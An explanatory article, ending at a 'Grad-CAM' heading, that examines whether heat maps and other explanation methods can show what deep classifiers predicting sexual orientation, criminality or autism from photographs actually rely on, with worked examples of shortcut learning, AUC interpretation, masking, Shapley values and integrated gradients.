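# Can explanation methods validate deep classifiers' predictions of personal traits?

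## What does it mean to validate a prediction about a person?

Researchers have trained computer programs to predict personal traits, such as sexual orientation, political orientation, personality or a diagnosis, from photographs. In 2017, for example, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University reported that a program did far better than chance at ranking photographs from a dating site by how likely the person pictured was to be gay. Critics have disputed their interpretation of the result ever since.

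Programs of this kind are deep classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a category or gives it a score. A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer works on the pixel values, each later layer works on the results of the one before, and the last produces the score. Some projects feed the numbers from an existing network into a simpler statistical model.

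A deep classifier learns from labelled photographs, not from rules that someone has written about jaws or hairstyles. Developers collect thousands of photographs, each with a label that records the answer the classifier has to reproduce, such as a questionnaire score or the sex of the partner sought in a dating profile. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network (its weights) until the network's scores are close to the labels. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) describes the result as a mathematical function from inputs to labels that people have defined.

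A large network can come close to memorising its training photographs, so success on those means little. Developers therefore train the classifier on some people and test it on others. The test group normally comes from the same source as the training group, with the same habits of posing and the same kinds of camera. Many different functions also fit any one set of training data. Bell and Wang (2024) write in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that there are infinitely many, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training finds. A good test result therefore does not show what in the photographs produced it.

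Explanation methods might fill that gap by identifying which parts of an input, which features or which training examples influenced a model's output. For photographs, the result is often a heat map, which colours each region of the image by how much it influenced the score. One way to make a heat map is to cover the photograph one patch at a time and record how much the score changes. If the score changes when the patch covers the nose but not when it covers the wallpaper, the researcher has some evidence that the classifier isn't relying on the wallpaper.

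### Three claims

A classifier that beats chance may lead its authors to make any of three claims, and papers often slide from one to another.

The predictive claim is that the score predicts the label in new data. Held-out testing tests this directly, but only for data of the same kind. Howard (2017), a data scientist who teaches deep learning, argued that the evidence in the dating-site case supported only a narrow claim, that in some situations a network can tell some photographs of a dating site's gay users from some photographs of heterosexual users. Howard thought the result would probably carry over to similar populations, but nobody knew how similar they would have to be. Howard also criticized the opposite headline, that AI cannot tell who is gay, as irresponsible.

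The source claim is that the prediction rests on the intended evidence, such as the face, and not on the background, the clothing or the camera. Authors usually present heat maps to defend this claim. Held-out testing is nearly useless for checking it. If one group of users takes pictures outdoors more often, that difference appears in both the training and test photographs, so a classifier that responds to daylight will pass.

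The trait claim is that the score measures the trait itself, or reveals a real link between appearance and trait. Psychologists discuss the measurement part as construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the characteristic it is said to measure. The trait claim can fail even when the predictive claim and the source claim are both true. *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West's course *Calling Bullshit*, illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. Suppose someone believes that the light of the Holy Spirit fills born-again Christians, too faintly for human eyes to see. The believer trains a network on Facebook photographs, and it uses the illumination of people's faces to pick out born-again Christians far better than chance. A heat map would highlight that illumination, as the believer expects. The likelier explanation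 is still that born-again Christians and other people present themselves differently on Facebook, in their grooming, expressions or style of photograph.

In 2020, Kabir and colleagues sorted faces into "normal", drug-addicted, autistic and criminal, and reported 89.5% accuracy across the four categories. They did not say how each image got its label. Andrews and colleagues think the labels were very probably just search terms, and they judge that every sample image in the autism category shows someone with a chromosomal disorder. A classifier trained on such images could use only the face and do very well on new images from the same search engine, but detect chromosomal disorders rather than autism.

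Critics seldom dispute the predictive claim. Bergstrom and West accept the dating-site results as reported but reject the conclusions drawn from them. Andrews and colleagues, who are much harsher about the field, also grant that the classifiers they reviewed predict held-out labels. But they argue that all natural data contain regularities, that collecting and labeling data adds more, and that either kind can have many causal explanations. None of the studies they examined had established construct validity.

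The trait claim is also why the subject is so contentious. It revives physiognomy, the practice of inferring character from outward appearance, chiefly the face. Physiognomy dates back at least to ancient Mesopotamia. Johann Kaspar Lavater made it fashionable in Europe in the late 18th century, and a century later Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise born criminals by their facial structure. Eugenicists used it to rank races and to justify forced sterilisation, which the Nazi state carried out on more than 400,000 people. Academics now widely regard physiognomy as pseudoscience, but *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (Jaeger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of a representative Dutch sample of 2,624 people believed in it at least somewhat. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang condemn physiognomy's racism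 and methods but maintain that modern science supports its main claim, that the face displays character to some extent.

### What an AUC of 0.81 means

The usual measure of a classifier's success is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Even the predictive claim is easy to overstate, because the AUC looks like a percentage of correct answers.

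Kosinski and Wang described their best AUC, 0.91 for men with five photographs each, as 91% accuracy, which Howard called quite misleading. Andrews and colleagues make the same common mistake when they report the study's AUCs for single photographs, 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, as accuracy scores. An AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to a randomly chosen person who lacks it. Someone using the classifier outside the laboratory doesn't have such pairs to compare, and has to pick a threshold and flag everyone who scores above it.

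Two further measures then matter: sensitivity, the share of people with the trait whom the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the classifier does not flag. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022) shows that this area (the AUC) overestimates the share of people classified correctly, even at the best threshold and with equal numbers in the two groups. In one of the paper's medical examples, a hormone test had an AUC of 0.92 and classified 83.5% of the patients correctly.

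The size of the gap depends on how the scores spread out. Suppose that the scores of people with the trait and people without it form two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.81 gives *d* ≈ 1.24. A threshold halfway between the centres lies 0.62 standard deviations from each, and Φ(0.62) ≈ 0.73. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore both about 0.73, and the classifier is right about 73% of people. For an AUC of 0.91 the same sum gives 83%.

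Among 1,000 people, of whom 50 have the trait, the classifier with the AUC of 0.81 would flag about 37 of the 50 and miss 13. It would also flag 27% of the other 950, or about 257 people, so about one in eight of the roughly 294 people flagged would have the trait. A program that flagged nobody would be worthless, yet it would be right about 950 of the 1,000 people.

Most of this comes from the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. If 500 of the 1,000 had it, 73% of those flagged would have it. If 10 had it, the figure would be under 3%. The AUC is the same in all three cases, which makes it useful for comparing classifiers but not for working out what being flagged means. Test sets with equal numbers in each group, which are common in this research, correspond to the most favorable of these cases.

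Raising the threshold makes a flagged man more likely to be gay, but it also misses more gay men. In Kosinski and Wang's example, the AUC is 0.91 and 70 of 1,000 men are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, as were nine of the top 10. Flagging only the top 10 therefore misses 61 gay men, while flagging the top 100 wrongly includes 53 straight men. Critics had objected that calling everyone straight would be right 93% of the time. Kosinski and Wang correctly reply that raw accuracy is a poor measure for an uncommon trait, and that someone looking for likely targets cares about the top of the list. But in the same reply they compare the 93% with "an accuracy of 91%", which is the AUC, not the accuracy.

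### Spurious for which claim?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but does not bear on the claim the prediction is meant to support. This definition differs from ordinary statistical usage, in which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang use an example to show why the statistical sense is awkward for prediction. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but someone could still forecast tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

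Machine-learning researchers mostly use other standards. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal definition. In 126 papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it did not carry over to new data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because relying on it could do harm, and in 53 because a human would not have used it (some papers gave several reasons). They conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer or user wanted and is rarely a property of the data. That seems right for predictions about people, so nobody can say whether a cue is spurious until researchers state what they are claiming.

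A classifier that sorted dating photographs by sexual orientation using only beards, eye make-up and baseball caps would still support a warning about privacy. Kosinski and Wang argue that the threat would not necessarily shrink even if grooming, lifestyle and fashion accounted for all the differences, since people make many of these choices unconsciously and might have to change how they live to hide them. Howard, though critical of their study, similarly argues that if a government can sort photographs by sexual orientation, the cause of the difference may not matter.

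The same classifier is useless as evidence about biology. The 2017 study linked its findings to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and face shape. Beards and caps are not evidence for or against that theory. Bergstrom and West think grooming and self-presentation are the simplest explanation of the classifier's success, and they do not see how to reliably separate these from facial structure with photographs alone. They would want three-dimensional measurements of faces.

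Some cues are spurious even for the privacy warning. Suppose that the gay and heterosexual profiles had come from two websites that compress images differently, and that the classifier had learned to detect the difference in compression. It would pass every test on held-out profiles, but a government could not use it to infer sexual orientation from passport photographs. Researchers who claim only to be issuing a warning still have to rule out cues that would be absent from the photographs the warning is about.

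Defending one claim does not justify relying on another. Kosinski and Wang state that their study is "not about sexual orientation or its origins". Yet in the same note they cite the study's agreement with the prenatal hormone theory as support for the classifier's validity, and the 2017 paper, as Bergstrom and West quote it, found "strong support" for the theory. The reply about grooming may defend the warning, but not the hormone theory, because if grooming accounts for the differences, the photographs offer no evidence about hormones.

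## How do classifiers learn cues unrelated to the trait?

At each step of training, the algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of photographs. After many thousands of steps, the network responds to whatever was correlated with the label in the training photographs. The procedure does not distinguish between a jaw and a shirt, so a feature unrelated to the trait can lower the error just as well as a related one.

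*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcut learning as learning a rule that works on standard test data but fails when conditions change. In one example, a simple network was trained on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned their positions and ignored the shapes themselves.

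A classifier could have passed the first test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. As long as the test pictures share the layout of the training pictures, its score cannot show which rule it learned. The same problem occurs with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

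### A collar and a real signal

Suppose a researcher collects portraits of 500 people with some trait and 500 without it. Of those with the trait, 450 wear a white collar, compared with 50 of those without it. The collar, a cue that has come up in real research of this kind, therefore matches the label 90% of the time. A facial feature that does indicate the trait matches the label only 60% of the time. The researcher trains a classifier on some of the portraits and tests it on the rest.

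If the classifier learns only the collar, it scores about 90% on the test portraits. If the researcher then balances the collars, so that half of each group wears one, its accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that learned only the facial feature would score 60% on both tests, so the less useful classifier scores higher on the usual, unbalanced test.

| What the classifier learned | Same-source portraits | Balanced collars |
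|---|---|---|
| Collar only | 90% | 50% |
| Facial feature only | 60% | 60% |
| Both, weighted to suit the training data | 90% | 50% |

Learning both cues is hardly better than learning the collar alone. If the cues vary independently within each group, a white collar multiplies the odds that someone has the trait by 9 (0.9/0.1), while the facial feature multiplies them by only 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The collar therefore outweighs the facial feature whenever they disagree, and even the best classifier using both gives the same yes-or-no answers as one using only the collar. The facial feature affects only the ranking of people whose collars are alike, which raises the AUC from 0.90 to about 0.92.

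The classifier also learns the collar first. In the simplest classifier, with one weight for each cue and both cues coded as +1 or −1, each weight initially grows at a rate proportional to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of portraits in which the cue matches the label. That is 0.8 for the collar and 0.2 for the facial feature, so the collar's weight starts out growing four times as fast. By the time the classifier makes full use of the collar, the facial feature's weight is growing at 36% of its initial rate, because most of the error has already gone. Half of that remaining growth comes from the one portrait in ten where collar and label disagree, and a large network can memorise those portraits.

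### Why networks favour some cues

The two cues in that arithmetic differ only in how well they match the label, but real cues also differ in how easy they are to learn. A white collar is a bright patch in roughly the same place in every portrait, while a facial feature may depend on small distances between many points. In 2024, Hermann and colleagues introduced the term "availability" for how easily a network can learn a feature. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises the current view that availability and predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) together determine which features a network uses. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that networks favour easy features even when harder ones predict the label better.

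A 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits, shows that availability alone can determine which cue a network uses. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough for a perfect score. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change its answers. Using bigger networks or several standard methods for making training more robust did not reduce this reliance. The 2026 paper does find attention to the vehicles when it isolates the top-ranked components of a trained network, so information about the harder cue may be present inside a network without affecting its answers.

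Theorists have proved parts of this for simplified networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that, early in training, a network learns a spurious feature faster than the real one if the spurious feature is strong enough and well enough correlated with the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights after each small batch of examples, in a task where the real signal is a combination of inputs.

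*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also gives shortcuts an early advantage, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion: the randomness of small batches eventually favours "core" features, whereas training on all the data at once favours shortcuts. However, it defines core features as strictly correct, and such features are rare in research on personal traits. The real signal in the collar example is wrong 40% of the time, so this result gives no reason to expect that longer training would stop the classifier from relying on the collar.

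The number of training photographs can affect which cues a classifier learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as compression. A learner tries to minimize the total bits needed to describe its rule and the labels that the rule fails to predict. It moves to a more complex rule only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the rule. In the collar example, adding the facial feature to the collar saves about 0.01 bits per portrait. If the feature took 1,000 bits to describe, the learner would add it only after nearly 100,000 portraits. Kasetty and colleagues also identify cases in which more data does harm, because it leads the learner to use complex cues that are themselves unreliable.

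The training algorithm also matters, but its effect varies. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits. When the pixel was faint, SGD's bias towards the dominant feature helped, because that feature was the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD did worse than Muon, a newer algorithm that learns features more evenly. A bias towards simple rules can also help. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) finds that this bias is stronger in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, than in plain networks, and that it makes transformers better at learning from noisy data. Developers therefore can't tell from a network's design which cue it will use, and have to look at how the photographs were collected.

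### "Criminality" from identity photographs

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a deep classifier could tell criminals from non-criminals with 89.51% accuracy and an AUC of 0.95. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair or scars. The photographs of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the web, and those of the 730 criminals came from the police. Of the 730, 330 were wanted suspects whose photographs the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied the other photographs in confidence. Answering "non-criminal" every time would have been right 61% of the time, so the classifier had clearly learned some difference between the two sets of photographs. But the source of the photograph matched the label in every case, which makes it a better cue than the collar in the toy example.

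Three facial measurements differed most in the study. In the criminals' photographs, the upper lip was on average 23% more curved, the inner corners of the eyes were 6% closer together, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 20% smaller. Critics suspected that the classifier was separating men who were smiling a little from men who were not. The smaller angle fits their suspicion, because a smile pulls the corners of the mouth apart and would widen that angle.

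Wu and Zhang (2016) reply in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* that they controlled for expressions such as smiling, though not for faint ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the typical non-criminal faces that the study generated, but found them "somewhat more relaxed". This is a large concession, because a relaxed face is also a cue. They add that all the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while organisations such as real estate companies and law firms took most of the others for their websites. Men have more reason to look pleasant in a photograph for their employer's website than in one for an identity card.

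Other critics had noticed that only some of the men wore white-collared shirts. Wu and Zhang answer that they cropped the images to the face and printed the full portraits only as illustrations, although their description of the crop includes the upper neck. They acknowledge that they could not control for socioeconomic status, and guess that accuracy would have dropped if they had. They also call it a "serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal.

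The researchers had put more work into ruling out the camera as the source of the result. They converted the images to greyscale, evened out the tones and smoothed away compression marks. When they added enough random noise to be visible, accuracy fell to 77%, still well above chance. A simpler model that used only the positions of landmarks such as the eye corners and the tip of the nose reached 84%. These checks make it less likely that the whole result came from a camera's electronic signature. They do not rule out the effects of expression, which moves the landmarks, or camera distance, which changes the apparent proportions of a face.

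Wu and Zhang also shuffled the labels at random, retrained, and got 48% accuracy. They conclude that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two groups can explain the original accuracy. The result is evidence against overfitting, where a classifier memorises accidental details of its training photographs. But shuffling the labels removes every link between photograph and label, including links through expression or source, so a classifier that relied entirely on one of these shortcuts would also drop to chance. The test therefore supports only the undisputed claim that the two sets of photographs differ.

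Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily a difference in image source can produce high accuracy. They mainly criticised a paper by Hashemi and Hall that had reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces. Every "criminal" image was a printed mugshot that a US standards agency had digitised with one model of camera and stored in a lossless format. Hashemi and Hall took all the "non-criminal" images from five other collections of live portraits, stored in a lossy format, and converted them from colour to grey.

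For their demonstration, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots from the agency and 1,721 faces from a public collection of news-style photographs. They reduced each image to counts of its edge directions and trained a simple, non-deep classifier on 60% of the images. It sorted the remaining 40% with 95.86% accuracy. They then ran it on 689 portraits from a third collection, in which probably few if any of the subjects had a conviction, and it classified 63% of the portraits as criminal.

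This shows that a classifier can reach over 90% accuracy by telling collections apart. It does not show that Wu and Zhang's classifier did so, since the demonstration used other photographs and a different method, and Wu and Zhang had taken precautions. Still, it is up to them to rule this out, and their data cannot do so. Because they had no criminals and non-criminals from the same source, no analysis of accuracy on those photographs can separate differences between the men from differences between the sources. Some medical research during the pandemic used the same design. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that classifiers trained on positive and negative X-rays from separate datasets owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and described the confounding as "near worst-case".

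Wu and Zhang also used their error rates to calm fears about misuse. They calculated that, with a crime rate of 0.36%, a man flagged by the classifier would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. Even that figure assumes that the classifier would be as accurate on the general public as on their photographs.

### Autism from children's faces

In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism, added others as a comparison group, and uploaded them to Kaggle, a site where people share data for machine learning. The dataset held more than 2,900 faces, half of them labeled "autistic". According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, at least 90 publications cite some version of it. In November 2025 the publisher Springer Nature began retracting 38 works that relied on it. Becker's Behavioral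 Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reported the following March that most of the retractions were complete.

In one earlier case, *Diagnosis of Autism in Children via Deep Learning* (Hosseini et al.) reported 94.6% accuracy on a dataset from Kaggle. The journal's publisher, Frontiers, retracted the paper in May 2023 (*Retraction*, 2023).

Nobody can confirm whether any child in Piosenka's dataset has autism, because nobody knows who the children are. Springer Nature judged the data unreliable and found that they were collected without ethical approval or consent. Tim Kersjes, the publisher's head of research integrity, told reporters that the comparison photographs came from across the internet. The labels therefore also coincide with a difference in where the photographs appeared.

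It is only a suspicion that the classifiers used this difference. The publisher did not base its retractions on evidence that a network had relied on, say, image quality. In The Transmitter, the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop argues instead that the children's poses, lighting and expressions vary so much that real facial differences, if there are any, would be harder to detect. Such variation lowers accuracy if it is the same in both groups, but it becomes a cue if it differs between them. High accuracy on such varied photographs is therefore a reason to suspect that the variation differed between the groups, but someone would have to test that. The underlying question is not absurd, since the face and brain develop at around the same time in the womb. The autism researcher Gail Alvares considers it a valid line of research for anyone with a large, controlled sample and confirmed diagnoses.

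### Autism from the retina

Better diagnoses do not stop classifiers from learning unrelated cues. For *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (2023), Kim, Hong and colleagues photographed the retinas of 479 children and adolescents with clinical diagnoses of autism and compared the images with photographs of 479 others matched for age and sex. Their classifiers made no errors on held-out participants, with an AUC of 1.00.

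Heat maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. To check the maps, Kim and colleagues blacked out the images 5% at a time, starting with the areas rated least important. The AUC did not fall notably even with 95% of the image blacked out. The researchers concluded that the optic disc is crucial for telling the groups apart, and cited earlier findings of thinner retinal nerve fibres in autistic people.

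Another possibility is that the classifier learned differences in how the photographs were taken. According to the study's methods section, the researchers photographed the autistic participants between April and October 2022, but took the comparison photographs from hospital records dating from 2007 to 2023. Most of the comparison images had panels showing age, sex and examination date, which the researchers removed by cropping the top and bottom of every image. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024) quotes the study's account that the autistic children sat in a specially prepared space and the others in a general ophthalmology examination room. The paper lists five limitations, but none mentions the different rooms or years. In the first, the researchers even describe using a single hospital as a way of controlling variation in photographic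 settings.

A difference in colour, exposure or sharpness affects the whole image, so it could remain detectable after 95% of the image is erased. The result of the erasing test is therefore as consistent with a camera cue as with a sign in the optic disc. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcut learning in medical images, similarly concludes from eye photographs used in glaucoma detection that a model may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature.

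When the classifiers had to separate severe from milder autism, every photograph came from the autistic group, and the AUC dropped to 0.74 on one clinical scale and 0.44, worse than guessing, on another. A drop would be expected if the perfect score came from the difference in source, but also if severity is harder to see, so the comparison gives reason to suspect the source without proving it.

The critic at Thinking Person's Guide to Autism considers it obvious that the classifiers recognised the room, partly because they agreed perfectly with fallible diagnoses. The critic argues that a real autism detector should have found at least one child whom doctors had missed among the 479 supposedly non-autistic children. The argument has some force, but it is weaker than it seems because each test set held only 15% of the participants, including about 72 from the comparison group. At the US rate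 of one child in 36, two of them would be autistic, and the expected number is lower because the researchers had already excluded children with a known diagnosis. Nobody has reported the direct test, with both groups photographed in one room, in the same period and on the same equipment.

### Beer and beans from knee X-rays

It is hard to confirm that a classifier relies on cues unrelated to a trait, because a real link between the trait and the image usually remains possible. In a 2024 study, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital network in New Hampshire, chose traits for which hardly anyone would believe in such a link. They trained a standard image network on knee X-rays from a large US arthritis project to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports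 AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. If the scores of people with and without each trait form bell curves of equal width, the network would classify about 67% of people correctly for beer and 59% for beans in evenly split groups.

The team also showed that the X-rays contain many cues a network could use as shortcuts. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) report that a network could identify the clinical centre that had produced an X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. A network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove such cues had little effect. Hill says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that when you block one of these elements, the network "will instead learn another it previously ignored".

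The cues behind the beer predictions remain unknown. The researchers caution that a network may be able to learn a variable such as the year without using it in another task. Some of the cues may be in the knee itself. Men have larger knees than women and on average drink more beer, so a network could do better than chance from bone size alone. Sex would then be a confounder that changing the X-ray machine could not remove.

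The figure for beer is slightly higher than the AUC of 0.71 that Kosinski and Wang obtained for women's sexual orientation from single photographs. An AUC of that size is therefore no evidence that their classifier didn't rely on a shortcut, though the comparison doesn't show that it did.

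## How do explanation methods work?

Explanation methods examine the trained classifier itself rather than its performance on a test set. Some alter the photograph and record how the classifier's score changes. Others use the network's internal calculations to work out how the score depends on each pixel, on the activity between layers or on the training photographs. These methods measure different things, so two correct calculations can rank the parts of the same face differently. In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the score that a classifier gives to photograph *x*.

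### Masking

The simplest method, covering a photograph one patch at a time, is called masking or occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a grey square. The importance of a patch *p* is the drop in the score:

importance of *p* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* masked)

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network was identifying the object in a photograph or using its surroundings. Every claim about the source of a classifier's prediction addresses the same question. To test this, they masked parts of photographs with a square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, masking the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". Kosinski and Wang later used masking to defend their sexual orientation classifier.

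Masking replaces one patch of the image with grey, leaving the rest unchanged, and measures how far the score falls. A face with a grey square over its nose is unlike anything in the training data, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that a score may drop simply because the network has never seen such an image. The size of the square also matters, since a small one may cover only part of a cue. A cue that fills the whole image remains visible around any square, as may have happened with the retina photographs.

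Turning the drops into a coloured map can lose more information. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) expresses each drop as a share of the original score, adds it to every pixel under the mask, and divides the map by its total. After that division, a photograph in which the mask with the largest effect lowered the score by 1% can produce the same map as one in which it lowered the score by 90%.

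### Two patches, worked by hand

Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 1 if either of two patches shows some cue, and 0 otherwise. If both patches show the cue, masking either one leaves the score at 1 because the other still shows it. Masking one patch at a time therefore gives both patches zero importance, although the model responds to nothing else. Only masking both at once would lower the score to 0.

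Another approach uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them the basis of a widely used method called SHAP. The calculation starts with every patch hidden, reveals the patches one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the score. It then averages each patch's credit over all possible orders of revealing them.

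Two patches have two possible orders. If the left patch comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, and the right patch adds nothing. If the right patch comes first, it gets all the credit. On average, each gets one half. For *M* patches, the Shapley value of patch *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ *s*! (*M* − *s* − 1)! / *M*! × (*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*))

The sum runs over every set *S* of patches that leaves out *i*, *s* is the number of patches in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the score with only those patches visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in *S* come before *i*. Here the fraction is ½ for both the empty set and the set containing the other patch, so each patch gets ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

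Both results are correct under their methods' definitions. Masking measures the effect of removing one patch, which is zero here. Shapley values take the whole difference in the classifier's output between the full photograph and a fully hidden one, and divide it among the patches.

Duplicate cues like these are common in photographs of people. A camera flash lights both cheeks, and someone who wears lipstick may also wear earrings. If a researcher masks the background and the score does not change, the rest of the photograph was enough to produce that score. The classifier may still respond to the background, and may depend on it when the face is less informative.

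Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, features missing from the input must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof doesn't specify what should replace a hidden patch of an image, though a network needs a value for every pixel. SHAP averages over what the hidden patches might have contained, given the visible ones. The usual shortcut ignores the visible patches when filling in the hidden ones, so it may test one person's mouth on another person's face. Exact scores also take a lot of computation. Twenty patches have about a million combinations, so in practice developers test only a sample.

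### Gradients and integrated gradients

Calculus offers a faster route. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the classifier near a given photograph by a simple weighted sum of the pixels:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*f*/∂*x* at that photograph

Each entry of *w* is a gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. For a colour photograph, the map shows the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour values. It highlights the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

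Gradients also describe only how the score responds to very small changes in the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that rises with an input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the entire score comes from that input.

A gradient map would also leave both patches blank in the two-patch model. Let *a* and *b* be the strength of the cue in each patch, from 0 to 1, and let the score be *a* + *b* − *ab*, which equals 1 if either cue is at full strength. The gradient is 1 − *b* for *a* and 1 − *a* for *b*, so both gradients are zero when both cues are at full strength.

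Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids the flat region by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. The method fades gradually from the baseline to the photograph and adds up the gradients on the way:

importance of pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*t*

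In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are usually enough. The importances add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score. In the two-patch model, both cues have strength *t* at each point on the path, so the gradient for *a* is 1 − *t*. Its average from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 is ½, the same as the Shapley value.

The two methods can also give different results. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function returns the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is 0 for both inputs, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit. The researchers concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

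The choice of baseline affects which parts of a face the map can highlight. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel always gets zero importance. A classifier could rely on black spectacle frames, and the map would still show the frames themselves as unimportant.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a faulty explanation from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the image. They also argued that only their method satisfied certain sets of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions. But even if only one method satisfies a set of axioms,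 it may not be the one a user needs, as three variants of the two-patch model show. The figures are each patch's importance when both cues are at full strength.

| Rule for the score | Masking | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough (*a* + *b* − *ab*) | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Both cues are necessary (*ab*) | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Each cue adds half ((*a* + *b*)/2) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

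The last two columns don't distinguish the three rules, even though removing one cue would leave the answer unchanged under the first rule and reverse it under the second. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the network's logic. Masking distinguishes the three rules in this example, but it misses a cue whenever a second one duplicates it.

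### Grad-CAM

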